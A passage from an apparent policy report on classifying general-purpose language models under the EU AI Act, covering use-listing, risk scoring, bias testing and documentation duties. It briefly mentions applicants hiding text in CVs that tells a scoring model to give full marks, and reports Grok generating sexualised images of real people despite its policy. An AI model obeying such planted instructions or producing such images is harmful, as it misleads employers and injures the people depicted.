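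A list may need to divide uses finely. A system that only writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. A developer that lists "help with job advertisements" as a single use would miss this distinction.

The draft places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 includes foreseeable high-risk uses in it. These statements are consistent if a foreseeable use counts as part of the intended purpose unless the provider has consistently excluded it, in which case it counts as misuse.

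Elsewhere the Commission gives less weight to what a system could do. It writes that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could select a self-employed person. To fall within the election category, a system must be directed at influencing elections, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The Commission also says that a general-purpose chatbot falls outside that category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. The same approach in recruitment would favour a chatbot that declines to rank CVs over one whose terms merely prohibit such ranking.

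### Objections to the draft

The software industry objects most strongly to the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that this wording makes classification depend on what a system can do instead of its purpose. It also argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, and that Article 25 already makes the company that repurposes a system responsible for it.

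BSA overstates what the draft requires. Paragraph 12 calls for consistent limits in the provider's materials and does not require the provider to prevent every use. But BSA has a point about uncertainty. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA asked for examples of sufficient contractual limits, and for the Commission to give weight to usage policies and contract terms that limit high-risk uses. The request for examples seems reasonable. A policy's weight should depend on enforcement, since a provider that closes accounts used to screen job applicants has done more to limit that use than one that only forbids it.

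Banks are worried about their position as customers. In *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), AFME, a trade association for large banks, argues that a provider's failure to exclude high-risk uses should not by itself create a presumption of high-risk use. AFME would require positive evidence that the provider promotes or facilitates the use. It also points out that deployers typically lack access to training data, design choices and fairness tests, so they would struggle to judge whether a provider had done enough to exclude high-risk uses.

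AFME's proposal would protect suppliers that forgot to write an exclusion, but also those that deliberately say nothing, which is the problem paragraph 12 addresses. A supplier that knows people will use its assistant for recruitment can easily write an exclusion, whereas it could be difficult to prove that the supplier encouraged that use.

Law firms differ on how strictly to read the paragraph. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads it as effectively creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers advertise uses in human resources and recruitment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the purpose of such systems "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. The draft's wording is "will be deemed", so DLA Piper's reading is closer to the text.

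According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities.

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the text was still a draft when BSA criticised it in September. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Until it does, a provider that relies on the exact wording of paragraph 12 risks having to revise its classification.

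### Starting with policies and sales material

Developers can start with their usage policies, which already separate permitted from excluded uses. Kevin Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type of restrictions varied widely between developers, so an integrator that switches models may find that the new policy forbids a use the old one permitted.

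Many policies permit sensitive uses under certain conditions. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 lists résumé screening and hiring tools among its high-risk uses, which require review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI is involved. But these requirements apply to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. They might therefore not cover the recruitment product, which sends its scores to a bank, even though the scores affect the applicants.

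The list should state the conditions attached to each use. "Ranking applicants" and "ranking applicants with a person reading every application" carry different risks, and the developer should assess the one its customers are likely to do in practice.

Next, the developer can compare the policy with its sales material, including demonstrations, customer stories and promises made by sales staff. If a customer in one of those stories praises faster shortlisting of job applicants, recruitment is in practice an intended use, even if the policy excludes it. The comparison also reveals inconsistencies that could matter under paragraph 12. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects providers to document all intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, which would require the sales and legal departments to work from the same list.

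Customers can also declare how they plan to use a model. OpenAI at first reviewed applications built on GPT-3 before customers could launch them. In November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing every product would be slow for a developer with thousands of customers, but a short form asking about the sector, the people affected and the decisions involved would take far less time. A declaration may be wrong or out of date, and a customer planning a forbidden use has little reason to be honest. Declarations are therefore more useful for finding legitimate uses the developer has overlooked than for catching forbidden ones.

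### How chemicals law lets customers add a use

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, gives customers a right that integrators lack under the AI Act. Article 37 lets a company tell its supplier in writing how it uses a chemical, so that the use becomes an "identified use". The customer must provide enough information for the supplier to work out how people and the environment would be exposed.

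REACH generally requires a chemical safety assessment for substances that a company makes or imports in quantities of ten tonnes or more a year. Where an assessment is required, the supplier then has to cover the new use. For a registered substance, it must do so within one month of the request or before the next delivery, whichever is later, provided that the customer asked at least a month before that delivery. If the supplier cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must give those reasons in writing to the customer and the European Chemicals Agency. A customer that uses the substance outside the supplier's conditions generally has to make its own assessment, with exemptions for cases such as small quantities. It can also choose to make its own assessment to keep its use secret.

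A similar rule for AI would let the recruitment company tell the developer in writing that it scores job applications in German and French from 0 to 100, and that employers usually read only the highest-scoring ones. The developer would then have to assess this use and either state the conditions for it or explain why it could not support it. Either answer would help the recruitment company more than a general warning about bias. The written request would also make it hard for the developer to claim later that it could not have foreseen the use.

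The comparison with chemicals has limits because a developer can update a model every few weeks, while a chemical keeps its properties from one delivery to the next. Chemical companies also describe uses with standard codes for sectors, products and processes, so a supplier can group similar requests. Without such codes, a developer with 18,000 business customers could receive thousands of differently worded letters about the same few uses. The developer would probably also need more than a month to build a sound test for a new use.

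### Finding out what people actually do

Conversation logs can show uses that no policy, brochure or customer mentioned, but reading them invades users' privacy. Several developers therefore use software that sorts the conversations and shows researchers only the totals.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, Anthropic's Clio. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. Finally, Clio removes groups that contain too few users or conversations. In a test on synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In a sample of one million conversations with the Claude chatbot, web and mobile app development made up over 10%, education over 7% and business strategy nearly 6%.

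OpenAI's consumer product had a different mix of uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) applied automated classifiers to about 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of use, while programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages.

Neither sample would show the recruitment product, because both come from chatbots for individual users. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 also covered one million transcripts from customers that connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of this traffic, compared with 36% on the chatbot. Customers delegated whole tasks to the model in 77% of these transcripts, while chatbot users did so in about half of their conversations. A developer that studied only its chatbot would therefore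 misjudge how its business customers use its models.

Large samples can still miss rare uses. If a use makes up a share p of all conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of finding no cases of a use in a sample of n conversations falls to 5% when the use's true share is about 3/n. If a sample of one million shows no cases, the true share could still be as high as about three in a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could mean 300 such conversations a day, even if the classifier recognised every case. Clio's minimum group size makes rare uses even harder to find, but without it the results could identify individual users.

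The share of traffic is also a poor measure of how many people a use affects. One recruiter's conversation could decide the prospects of 400 applicants, none of whom appears in the data as a user. A developer should therefore keep a use on its list if it is rare in the logs but each case could affect many people. When customers run downloaded copies of the model, the developer has no logs of that use and must rely on its other sources.

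### Imagining uses before release

Before release, the developer has no usage logs for the new model. It can study logs from earlier models, but for new abilities it has to imagine what people might do. Structured exercises help by making participants consider one group of people or one kind of failure at a time.

Buçinca, Pham, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) built one such method, *AHA!*. It combines a planned use with a type of AI failure and a group of affected people, then generates a short scenario for each combination. In a recruitment scenario, for example, an applicant returning from parental leave might receive a wrongly low score. Crowd workers and a language model then complete each scenario by describing a possible harm. Across five planned uses, the method produced 4,113 descriptions of possible harms. The crowd workers and the model together gave more varied answers than either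 did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI said the method suggested harms they would not have considered, but some warned that reviewing so many suggestions could be demanding.

While a person writes instructions for a model, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) displays related news reports of AI incidents, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it.

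The work of Herdel, Šćepanović, Bogucka and Quercia (2024) is closest to the developer's task of listing uses. Their tool, *ExploreGen*, prompts a language model to generate uses for a technology and classify them under the AI Act. They tested it on facial recognition with 25 practitioners, who found the uses realistic and judged 94.5% of the risk classifications accurate.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly measure whether people find the suggestions useful or plausible. None of the three studies compared a list made before release with what users did afterwards. A better test would be to finalize the list on release day, then count how many of the harmful uses found over the next year were on it.

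OpenAI's experience suggests that a list of foreseeable uses can omit some misuses and give too little attention to others that it names. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that the company's early work concentrated on disinformation. After releasing GPT-3, OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse it for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these and had expected others to be less common. Examples included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

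### How lists fail

Broad categories can obscure important differences between uses. In the ChatGPT study, requests to shorten a CV and to draft 380 rejection letters could both count as writing. A developer could mark "writing" as assessed after testing grammar and tone, without examining whether the model treats applicants fairly. A good entry names the task, the people affected and what the output will be used to decide, which still requires much less detail than a separate entry for every customer.

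An unenforced exclusion can make a list of uses misleading. OpenAI banned the use of its models for targeted political campaigning in March 2023. That August, the *Washington Post* reported that ChatGPT still wrote campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters when asked. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so outsiders often cannot tell which exclusions work. A developer should treat an excluded use as foreseeable until it has evidence that the exclusion works.

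Some uses appear only after release. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-3 to write software, but its researchers found that the model could produce simple programs from written descriptions. They then developed Codex, a model for programming. A list written before that discovery could have omitted what later became one of the main commercial uses of language models. The developer therefore needs to date its list and update it when it discovers new uses through monitoring.

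### The Grok images

Some failures happen even though the developer had ample warning. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not separate out images made without the subject's consent, so its estimate cannot show how many broke xAI's rules.

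xAI's usage policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The misuse was also easy to foresee. "Nudification" apps had existed for years, and in August 2025 *The Verge* had reported that Grok's video tool produced topless images of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The use would have belonged in the table's last row, as foreseeable but forbidden. Yet X released a feature that made it easier. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced blocks on editing real people into revealing clothing five days later.

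Regulators acted mainly under laws on online platforms. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before releasing them.

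A developer that copied its own list from the AI Act's high-risk uses would have missed this misuse, because the Act's list does not include making sexual images. The EU closed part of this gap by amending the Act in 2026. The European Commission's page on the Act now includes a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

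## Assessing risk across uses before release

Once the developer has listed the uses, it has to work out which could hurt people, how often and how badly, before deciding whether to release the model. It can't test several hundred uses separately, so it starts by grouping those likely to fail in the same way.

### Grouping uses and writing scenarios

Ranking job applicants, prospective tenants or university applicants involves comparing people using written records, so the developer can group these uses and adapt one test of unfair treatment to all of them. Drafting job advertisements is also part of recruitment, but it belongs in another group because the person who asked for the draft will read it and can correct it. Grouping by industry would put the two recruitment tasks together and hide this difference. Within each group, the developer should test at least the most common use and the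 one with the most at stake.

For each group, the developer then writes scenarios that describe how an output could lead to harm. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, propose nine categories of risk to guide this work, including fairness, privacy, security, performance and misuse. The categories are meant to cover harmful outcomes from any use of a system, including uses its developer did not intend. They help the developer look beyond the obvious problem, which for applicant ranking is bias. The security category, for example, might lead the developer to consider applicants who hide text in a CV telling the model to award full marks.

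A useful scenario is specific enough to measure. In the career-break case, the developer can measure how often the model deducts points for a break and how many places applicants drop as a result, but it has to ask its customers how far down the list recruiters read.

### Testing for the career-break penalty

The developer could take 1,000 applications and make two versions of each, identical except that one shows a career break. Suppose the versions with the break average 1.5 points less, and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average difference is then 8/√1000, or about 0.25, so the true penalty is probably between 1 and 2 points. With only 50 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.1, and the developer could not distinguish a 1.5-point penalty from chance.

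The test should resemble the product as closely as the developer can manage, with a real job description, a scoring scale and instructions like those a recruitment company would write. Sherman and Eisenberg warn that existing evaluations are poor at anticipating effects on people, and recommend adding tests on data relevant to the use. They also point out that an outside assessor has less reason to leave out embarrassing findings, while the developer knows more about the system and has more test results.

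### Estimating likelihood and severity

A simple way to compare uses is to estimate the harm each one would cause in a month:

Expected harm = monthly volume × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

All the figures in the next two tables are invented. Severity is a weight the developer chooses, with an embarrassing email counting as 1.

| Use | Monthly volume | Error rate | Errors not caught | Severity | Expected harm |
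|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 6,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 600 |
| Answering health questions | 500,000 | 2% | 20% | 10 | 20,000 |
| Scoring job applicants | 200,000 | 3% | 50% | 20 | 60,000 |

Email drafting has 30 times the volume of applicant scoring but a hundredth of the expected harm, mainly because people read their emails before sending them. A developer that allocated its testing by volume would spend most of it on the least harmful of the three uses.

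Several of these inputs are little better than guesses, so the developer should check whether the ranking survives when they change.

| Changed inputs | Emails | Health questions | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Recruiters miss 10% of scoring errors | 600 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Recruiters miss 95% of scoring errors | 600 | 20,000 | 114,000 |
| A wrong health answer has severity 40 | 600 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
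| Users miss 5% of email errors; applicant scoring has 1% errors, 10% missed, severity 5 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Emails rank above applicant scoring only in the last row, where four inputs change at once, so the developer can fairly safely treat email drafting as a low priority. The order of the other two uses is much less certain, because changing only the share of scoring errors that recruiters catch is enough to reverse it. The bank's recruiter never opens 380 of 400 applications, which suggests that recruiters may miss closer to 95% than 50% of the errors that push an applicant down the list. Asking ten customers how their recruiters work might improve this estimate more than another month of testing the model.

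The severity weights are harder to defend. Sherman and Eisenberg note that without data on actual harm, any such score depends on subjective weights, and therefore on the biases of whoever chooses them. They recorded only whether each risk was present, but they admit that this can also mislead, because a remote risk then counts as much as a likely one. Such yes-or-no records cannot rank uses, so scores seem better for setting priorities, provided that the developer discloses its weights and tries others.

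Errors can also be concentrated in one group without changing the average error rate. Suppose 20,000 of the 200,000 applicants have had a career break. If the error rate were 21% for them and 1% for everyone else, the average would still be 3% and the expected harm would still be 60,000. The developer therefore needs to calculate error rates for separate groups as well as for all applicants.

The formula works best for frequent, moderate harms. To assess the risk that a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, a developer would have to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous severity, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

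### Deciding what is acceptable and adding safeguards

A developer can rank uses by expected harm, but it also needs a standard for deciding whether to release the model. It could set a fixed limit, such as a maximum error rate for any group of applicants, or compare the model with what employers would do without it. If recruiters made more mistakes without the model, releasing it might help applicants on average. But a flaw in a widely used model could lead many employers to reject the same person, which is less likely when recruiters each make different mistakes.

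Experts disagree about fixed limits on risk. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on draft American guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argue that developers should not decide on release by comparing a risk estimate with a set probability and severity of harm. They suggest that thresholds could also refer to what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), however, asked for a recommendation on risk thresholds. The case against risk thresholds is strongest for rare catastrophes. A limit on how often a model misjudges job applications is much more practical, because a developer can measure that error rate.

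If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the calculation. For example, if removing employment dates from applications cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%, expected harm falls from 60,000 to 20,000. The developer also has to check whether the change causes other problems, since a model without the dates may be worse at judging experience.

A developer needs evidence that a safeguard works before relying on customers to carry it out. The developer's terms require a person to read every application before the bank rejects it. If the developer assumed that customers followed this rule and that their reviewers missed only 5% of errors, its estimate of expected harm would fall to 6,000, a tenth of the original figure, although nothing at the bank had changed. If no safeguard works well enough, the developer can exclude the use and enforce the exclusion, limit access to customers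 it has checked, or delay the release.

### What the AI Act requires before release

The AI Act requires a version of this procedure only for models with systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by training compute. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. The safety and security chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice turns these provisions into a sequence of steps.

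A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a framework that explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks. During development, it runs lighter evaluations at points it chose in advance, and it does a full assessment before release.

Every signatory begins the full assessment by identifying risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then writes scenarios for each risk it identifies.

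Next, the developer gathers information from sources other than model tests, such as research literature, past incidents and interviews with experts. It also evaluates the model using methods suited to the risk, such as question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by expert testers, or studies of how much the model helps people do something harmful. Some testing has to be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Under the chapter, independent outside evaluators must also take part unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

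The assessment must also consider how other companies could foreseeably build the model into their systems. Under the chapter's principles, this includes the system's architecture, the other software in it and the computing power available when it runs. A model might fail to break into a computer network when it can only answer questions, but succeed inside a product that lets it run code, read error messages and try again 50 times. Evaluators should therefore give the model tools similar to those it will probably have after release. The requirement to consider these integrations is the closest the Code comes to a duty to assess downstream uses, but it applies only to systemic risks.

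The developer uses the results to model how harm could happen and to estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words. It compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it set beforehand. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria include tiers based on the model's capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a known weapon. The criteria must leave a safety margin for evaluation errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

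The safeguards may include filtering dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking harmful outputs and releasing the model in stages. They must withstand attempts to get round them. The developer must also protect the weights from theft. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report that describes the model, the assessment and the reasons for releasing it.

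The career-break penalty could easily go unnoticed throughout this process. The chapter lists discrimination as an example of a risk to consider, and discriminatory bias as a model tendency that can cause such risks. But the developer has to pursue this risk only if it meets the definition of a systemic risk, which, as explained earlier, is a poor fit for a flaw that weaker models share. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Code for prioritising serious incidents over the combined effect of many biased outputs.

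The 15-trillion-token model falls below the compute threshold, so the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require its developer to investigate whether it gives unsafe health advice, scores applicants unfairly or makes up facts in legal documents. The high-risk rules will cover the ranking software, but an ordinary chatbot that answers health questions may not count as high-risk. If it does not, the Act does not require anyone in the chain to carry out a comparable assessment.

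### The American guidance on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. It is the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft.

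The guidelines recommend starting the risk assessment before training. The developer predicts the new model's abilities from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use, and collects evidence of how people have misused them. It then writes threat profiles that identify who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow.

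Such a profile would have been short for the sexualised images that Grok produced. The person misusing the model is an ordinary user who has someone else's photograph and only needs to type a request. Existing "nudification" apps would have served as the proxy and shown that demand was high. Making a biological weapon takes many more steps, including obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. A model that helps with one step may add little danger if the others remain difficult.

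The U.S. AI Safety Institute focuses on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of tools people already have. This avoids counting information that anyone can find with a search engine as a risk of the model. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If each developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, every release can appear to add little risk, even when the releases together add a lot.

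The testing advice is more detailed than most of the Code's. Developers can begin with quick automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and move to slower, more precise tests if the results are unclear or worrying. When testers cannot safely attempt the real harm, they may use a substitute task, but it should be at least as easy as the real one. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, that is some evidence that an attacker would fail at the real one, but failure at a harder substitute would show very little. The guidelines also suggest comparing earlier risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released, which would gradually show how reliable a developer's estimates are.

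The guidance covers more kinds of misuse than the Code's four compulsory risks but leaves out accidents. It therefore does not cover the career-break penalty, because an employer that unknowingly uses a biased ranking is not deliberately misusing the model. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits, objected that the first draft explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and false information. They argued that developers might conclude these harms mattered less, and that people can deliberately exploit a model's biases.

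NIST has since published drafts on related subjects. NIST (2026) asked for comments on guidance about automated benchmarks, including when they are more or less useful than other methods. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that requirements and evaluation methods can differ greatly between fields. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from November, is open for comment until 22 February.

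### Whether test results carry over to products

All of these procedures assume that a developer's test results apply to the products its customers will build. CDT and Data & Society argue that they often don't, for two reasons. First, the test may measure something that matters little in the product. A model's habit of agreeing with users could make it manipulative as a political adviser but hardly matters when it sets reminders. Second, the customer may change the model or its instructions in ways that weaken the safeguards the developer tested.

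The evidence on bias mostly supports them. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined a case almost identical to the recruitment example. Earlier experiments had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate could remove racial and gender bias from its hiring recommendations. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open ones. Bias returned, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. Where it appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of what many testers would have looked for.

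In *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues compared standard tests of gender and occupation bias with longer, more realistic tasks. They had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of fictional users and exercises for people learning English. Scores on the standard tests did not correlate significantly with bias in these texts. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased in the realistic tasks.

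Older studies found much the same in simpler systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They measured bias in the numerical representations of words, then in finished systems that detected hate speech or identified whom a pronoun referred to. The two measurements did not correlate reliably across tasks and languages. Steed and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reduced bias in a language model before fine-tuning it to recognise toxic comments or to identify people's occupations from their biographies. This did little to make the finished classifiers fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the remaining differences. A recruitment company that trains a model on its own past decisions could therefore undo much of the developer's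 work to reduce bias.

The gap also appears when people use models for medical advice. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some could use one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A developer that used the models' own error rate of about 5% in the expected-harm formula would have badly underestimated the risk.

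*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's offices as an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. An improved version performed much better there than the first, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters and gave away a games console. The case shows how much can depend on who is using a product, even when the software stays the same, though it is an anecdote with many possible explanations.

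Tests of ability seem to carry over across uses better than tests of bias. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used standard benchmark results from about 100 public models and found they could accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agent tests. This helps explain why rules on dangerous capabilities can rely more on model-level testing than rules on fairness can. But the agent tasks were also benchmarks, so the study does not show how the models would perform in a company's product.

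Most of these experiments used models much weaker than those on sale in late 2026, and newer models may do better. But stronger models do not remove the underlying problem, because the customer still chooses the instructions, the data and the people who see the output. Developers should therefore test each model in several imitation products and report the range of results. If the career-break penalty is half a point under one set of instructions and four points under another, the recruitment company needs to know both figures and then test its own product.

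### Is assessing every use workable?

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, criticise the Council's 2022 plan to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. They argue that assessing every possible high-risk use would be practically impossible, because a language model has so many potential uses that its developer would have to analyse countless hypothetical situations, most of which would never occur. They add that the cost would favour the largest companies and could drive smaller developers out of the market. The paper proposes instead that most high-risk duties fall on the companies that use a model for a particular high-risk purpose, and that companies along the chain be required to cooperate.

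Critics are clearly right that a literal duty to assess every use would be impractical. If a good test costs €200,000, building one for each of 18,000 business customers would cost €3.6 billion and still not cover customers who signed up later.

Testing by class is far cheaper. If the developer sorted its permitted uses into 40 classes and built one test for each, it would spend €8 million. These tests don't require details about individual customers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended a related distinction between risks a developer can predict and those that depend on context.

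The hiring experiment shows the limits of this reply. Two products in the same class can behave differently because only one employer's instructions mention its culture. A class-level test can therefore reveal a problem but cannot rule it out for every product in the class, so the developer should act on a bad result and treat a good one as provisional.

Developers could instead assess capabilities, as the Code does for weapons and cyberattacks. There are far fewer dangerous capabilities than uses, and the ability to design a weapon is dangerous in almost any product. But capability tests would miss the career-break penalty, because the model is able to score the two versions of an application equally and simply tends not to. Developers can use capability tests for severe misuse, but they need to test by class of use to find everyday harms.

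Hacker and colleagues make an exception for discrimination. They consider it too important to leave to the companies using the model, and would require developers to work to make their training data balanced and representative. That would help with some kinds of bias, but experiments by Steed and colleagues suggest that correcting the model early on is not enough. Raman and colleagues are also sceptical of relying on the choice of training data. In their view, the law cannot define a fair outcome for a model with so many uses, but it can require companies to take steps such as studying how development choices affect fairness later and disclosing whom they supply.

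A duty to test classes of permitted use would fit that approach, though €8 million, a trivial sum for the largest developers, would ruin a small one. The law could begin with the few classes in which errors do the most damage and add others as the model gains customers. Developers could also share tests, since a good set of paired job applications can be used to test any company's model. They would have to keep some of the applications secret, because otherwise models might learn the right answers from their training data without treating real applicants any better.

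## Documenting the model for downstream companies

The developer might find that the career-break penalty varies from half a point to four points depending on the instructions. The recruitment company can use that result only if the developer passes it on. The AI Act lists the information that developers must give integrators about each model, but a developer could supply every item on the list and still leave this result out.

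### What the developer must give integrators

Article 53(1)(b) requires a developer to write documentation, keep it up to date, and make it available to companies that intend to build the developer's model into their own AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, current to 27 July 2026, the documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act, and contain at least the items listed in Annex XII. Developers of qualifying open-source models are exempt, unless the model carries systemic risk.

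The duty also covers companies that have not yet integrated a model but intend to, so the recruitment company can ask for the documentation before it chooses a supplier. The information is most useful then, because switching models later would mean rewriting instructions and repeating tests.

The table follows the list on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page and gives an example of what the recruitment company could learn from each item.

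| Annex XII item | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can be part of | Whether the developer designed the model to score or compare documents |
| Acceptable use policy | The condition that a person reads every application before a rejection |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Whether the model is available from the developer, through a cloud company or as a download |
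| Interaction with outside hardware and software | How the model can query a database of applicants |
| Versions of relevant software | Which version of the developer's programming tools the product needs |
| Architecture and number of parameters | A dense model with 100 billion parameters |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether the model can read a scanned CV |
| Licence | Whether the company may fine-tune the model |
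| Technical means of integration | Instructions, tools and infrastructure for connecting the product |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long CV, the job description and the instructions fit into one request |
| Training, testing and validation data: type, origin and curation | Whether the data came from public websites or licensed collections, and how the developer filtered it |

Most of these items would help an engineer connect the model to a product. Only a few have much to do with fairness. None requires the developer to report test results, so a developer could describe its testing data without revealing how the model performed on it.

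But the list is only a minimum, and the documentation must also give integrators a good understanding of the model's limitations. A developer that knew about the four-point penalty, and knew that the customer ranked job applicants, would struggle to argue that it had met this requirement if it withheld the result. A customer is in a weaker position if the developer never tested for the penalty, because Article 53 requires documentation of the model's limitations but does not specify which ones the developer must look for.

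### What only the authorities can see

Developers must also prepare a fuller technical file for the AI Office and national authorities, which can see it on request. Annex XI sets out its minimum contents. The file covers most of what integrators receive, plus how the developer trained the model, what it trained the model to optimise, and the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices. It also includes the size of the training dataset, how the developer selected the data and looked for biases in it, and the computing power and energy used. Article 53 also requires the results of the developer's evaluations. For models with systemic risk, the file must describe the evaluations in more detail, including any adversarial testing.

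Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, call Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI. That is nearly right, but a few practical details, such as the maximum input size, appear only in Annex XII. The difference matters for the career-break penalty because the developer's bias-detection methods and evaluation results appear only in Annex XI, which lists the information for authorities.

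A national authority inspecting the recruitment company's ranking product can ask the AI Office to obtain the developer's file. The inspector could then read about the model's biases, but the authority must keep what it learns confidential. The recruitment company still could not see this information, even though it has to prove that its product complies.

### The Code's form and its 14-day limit

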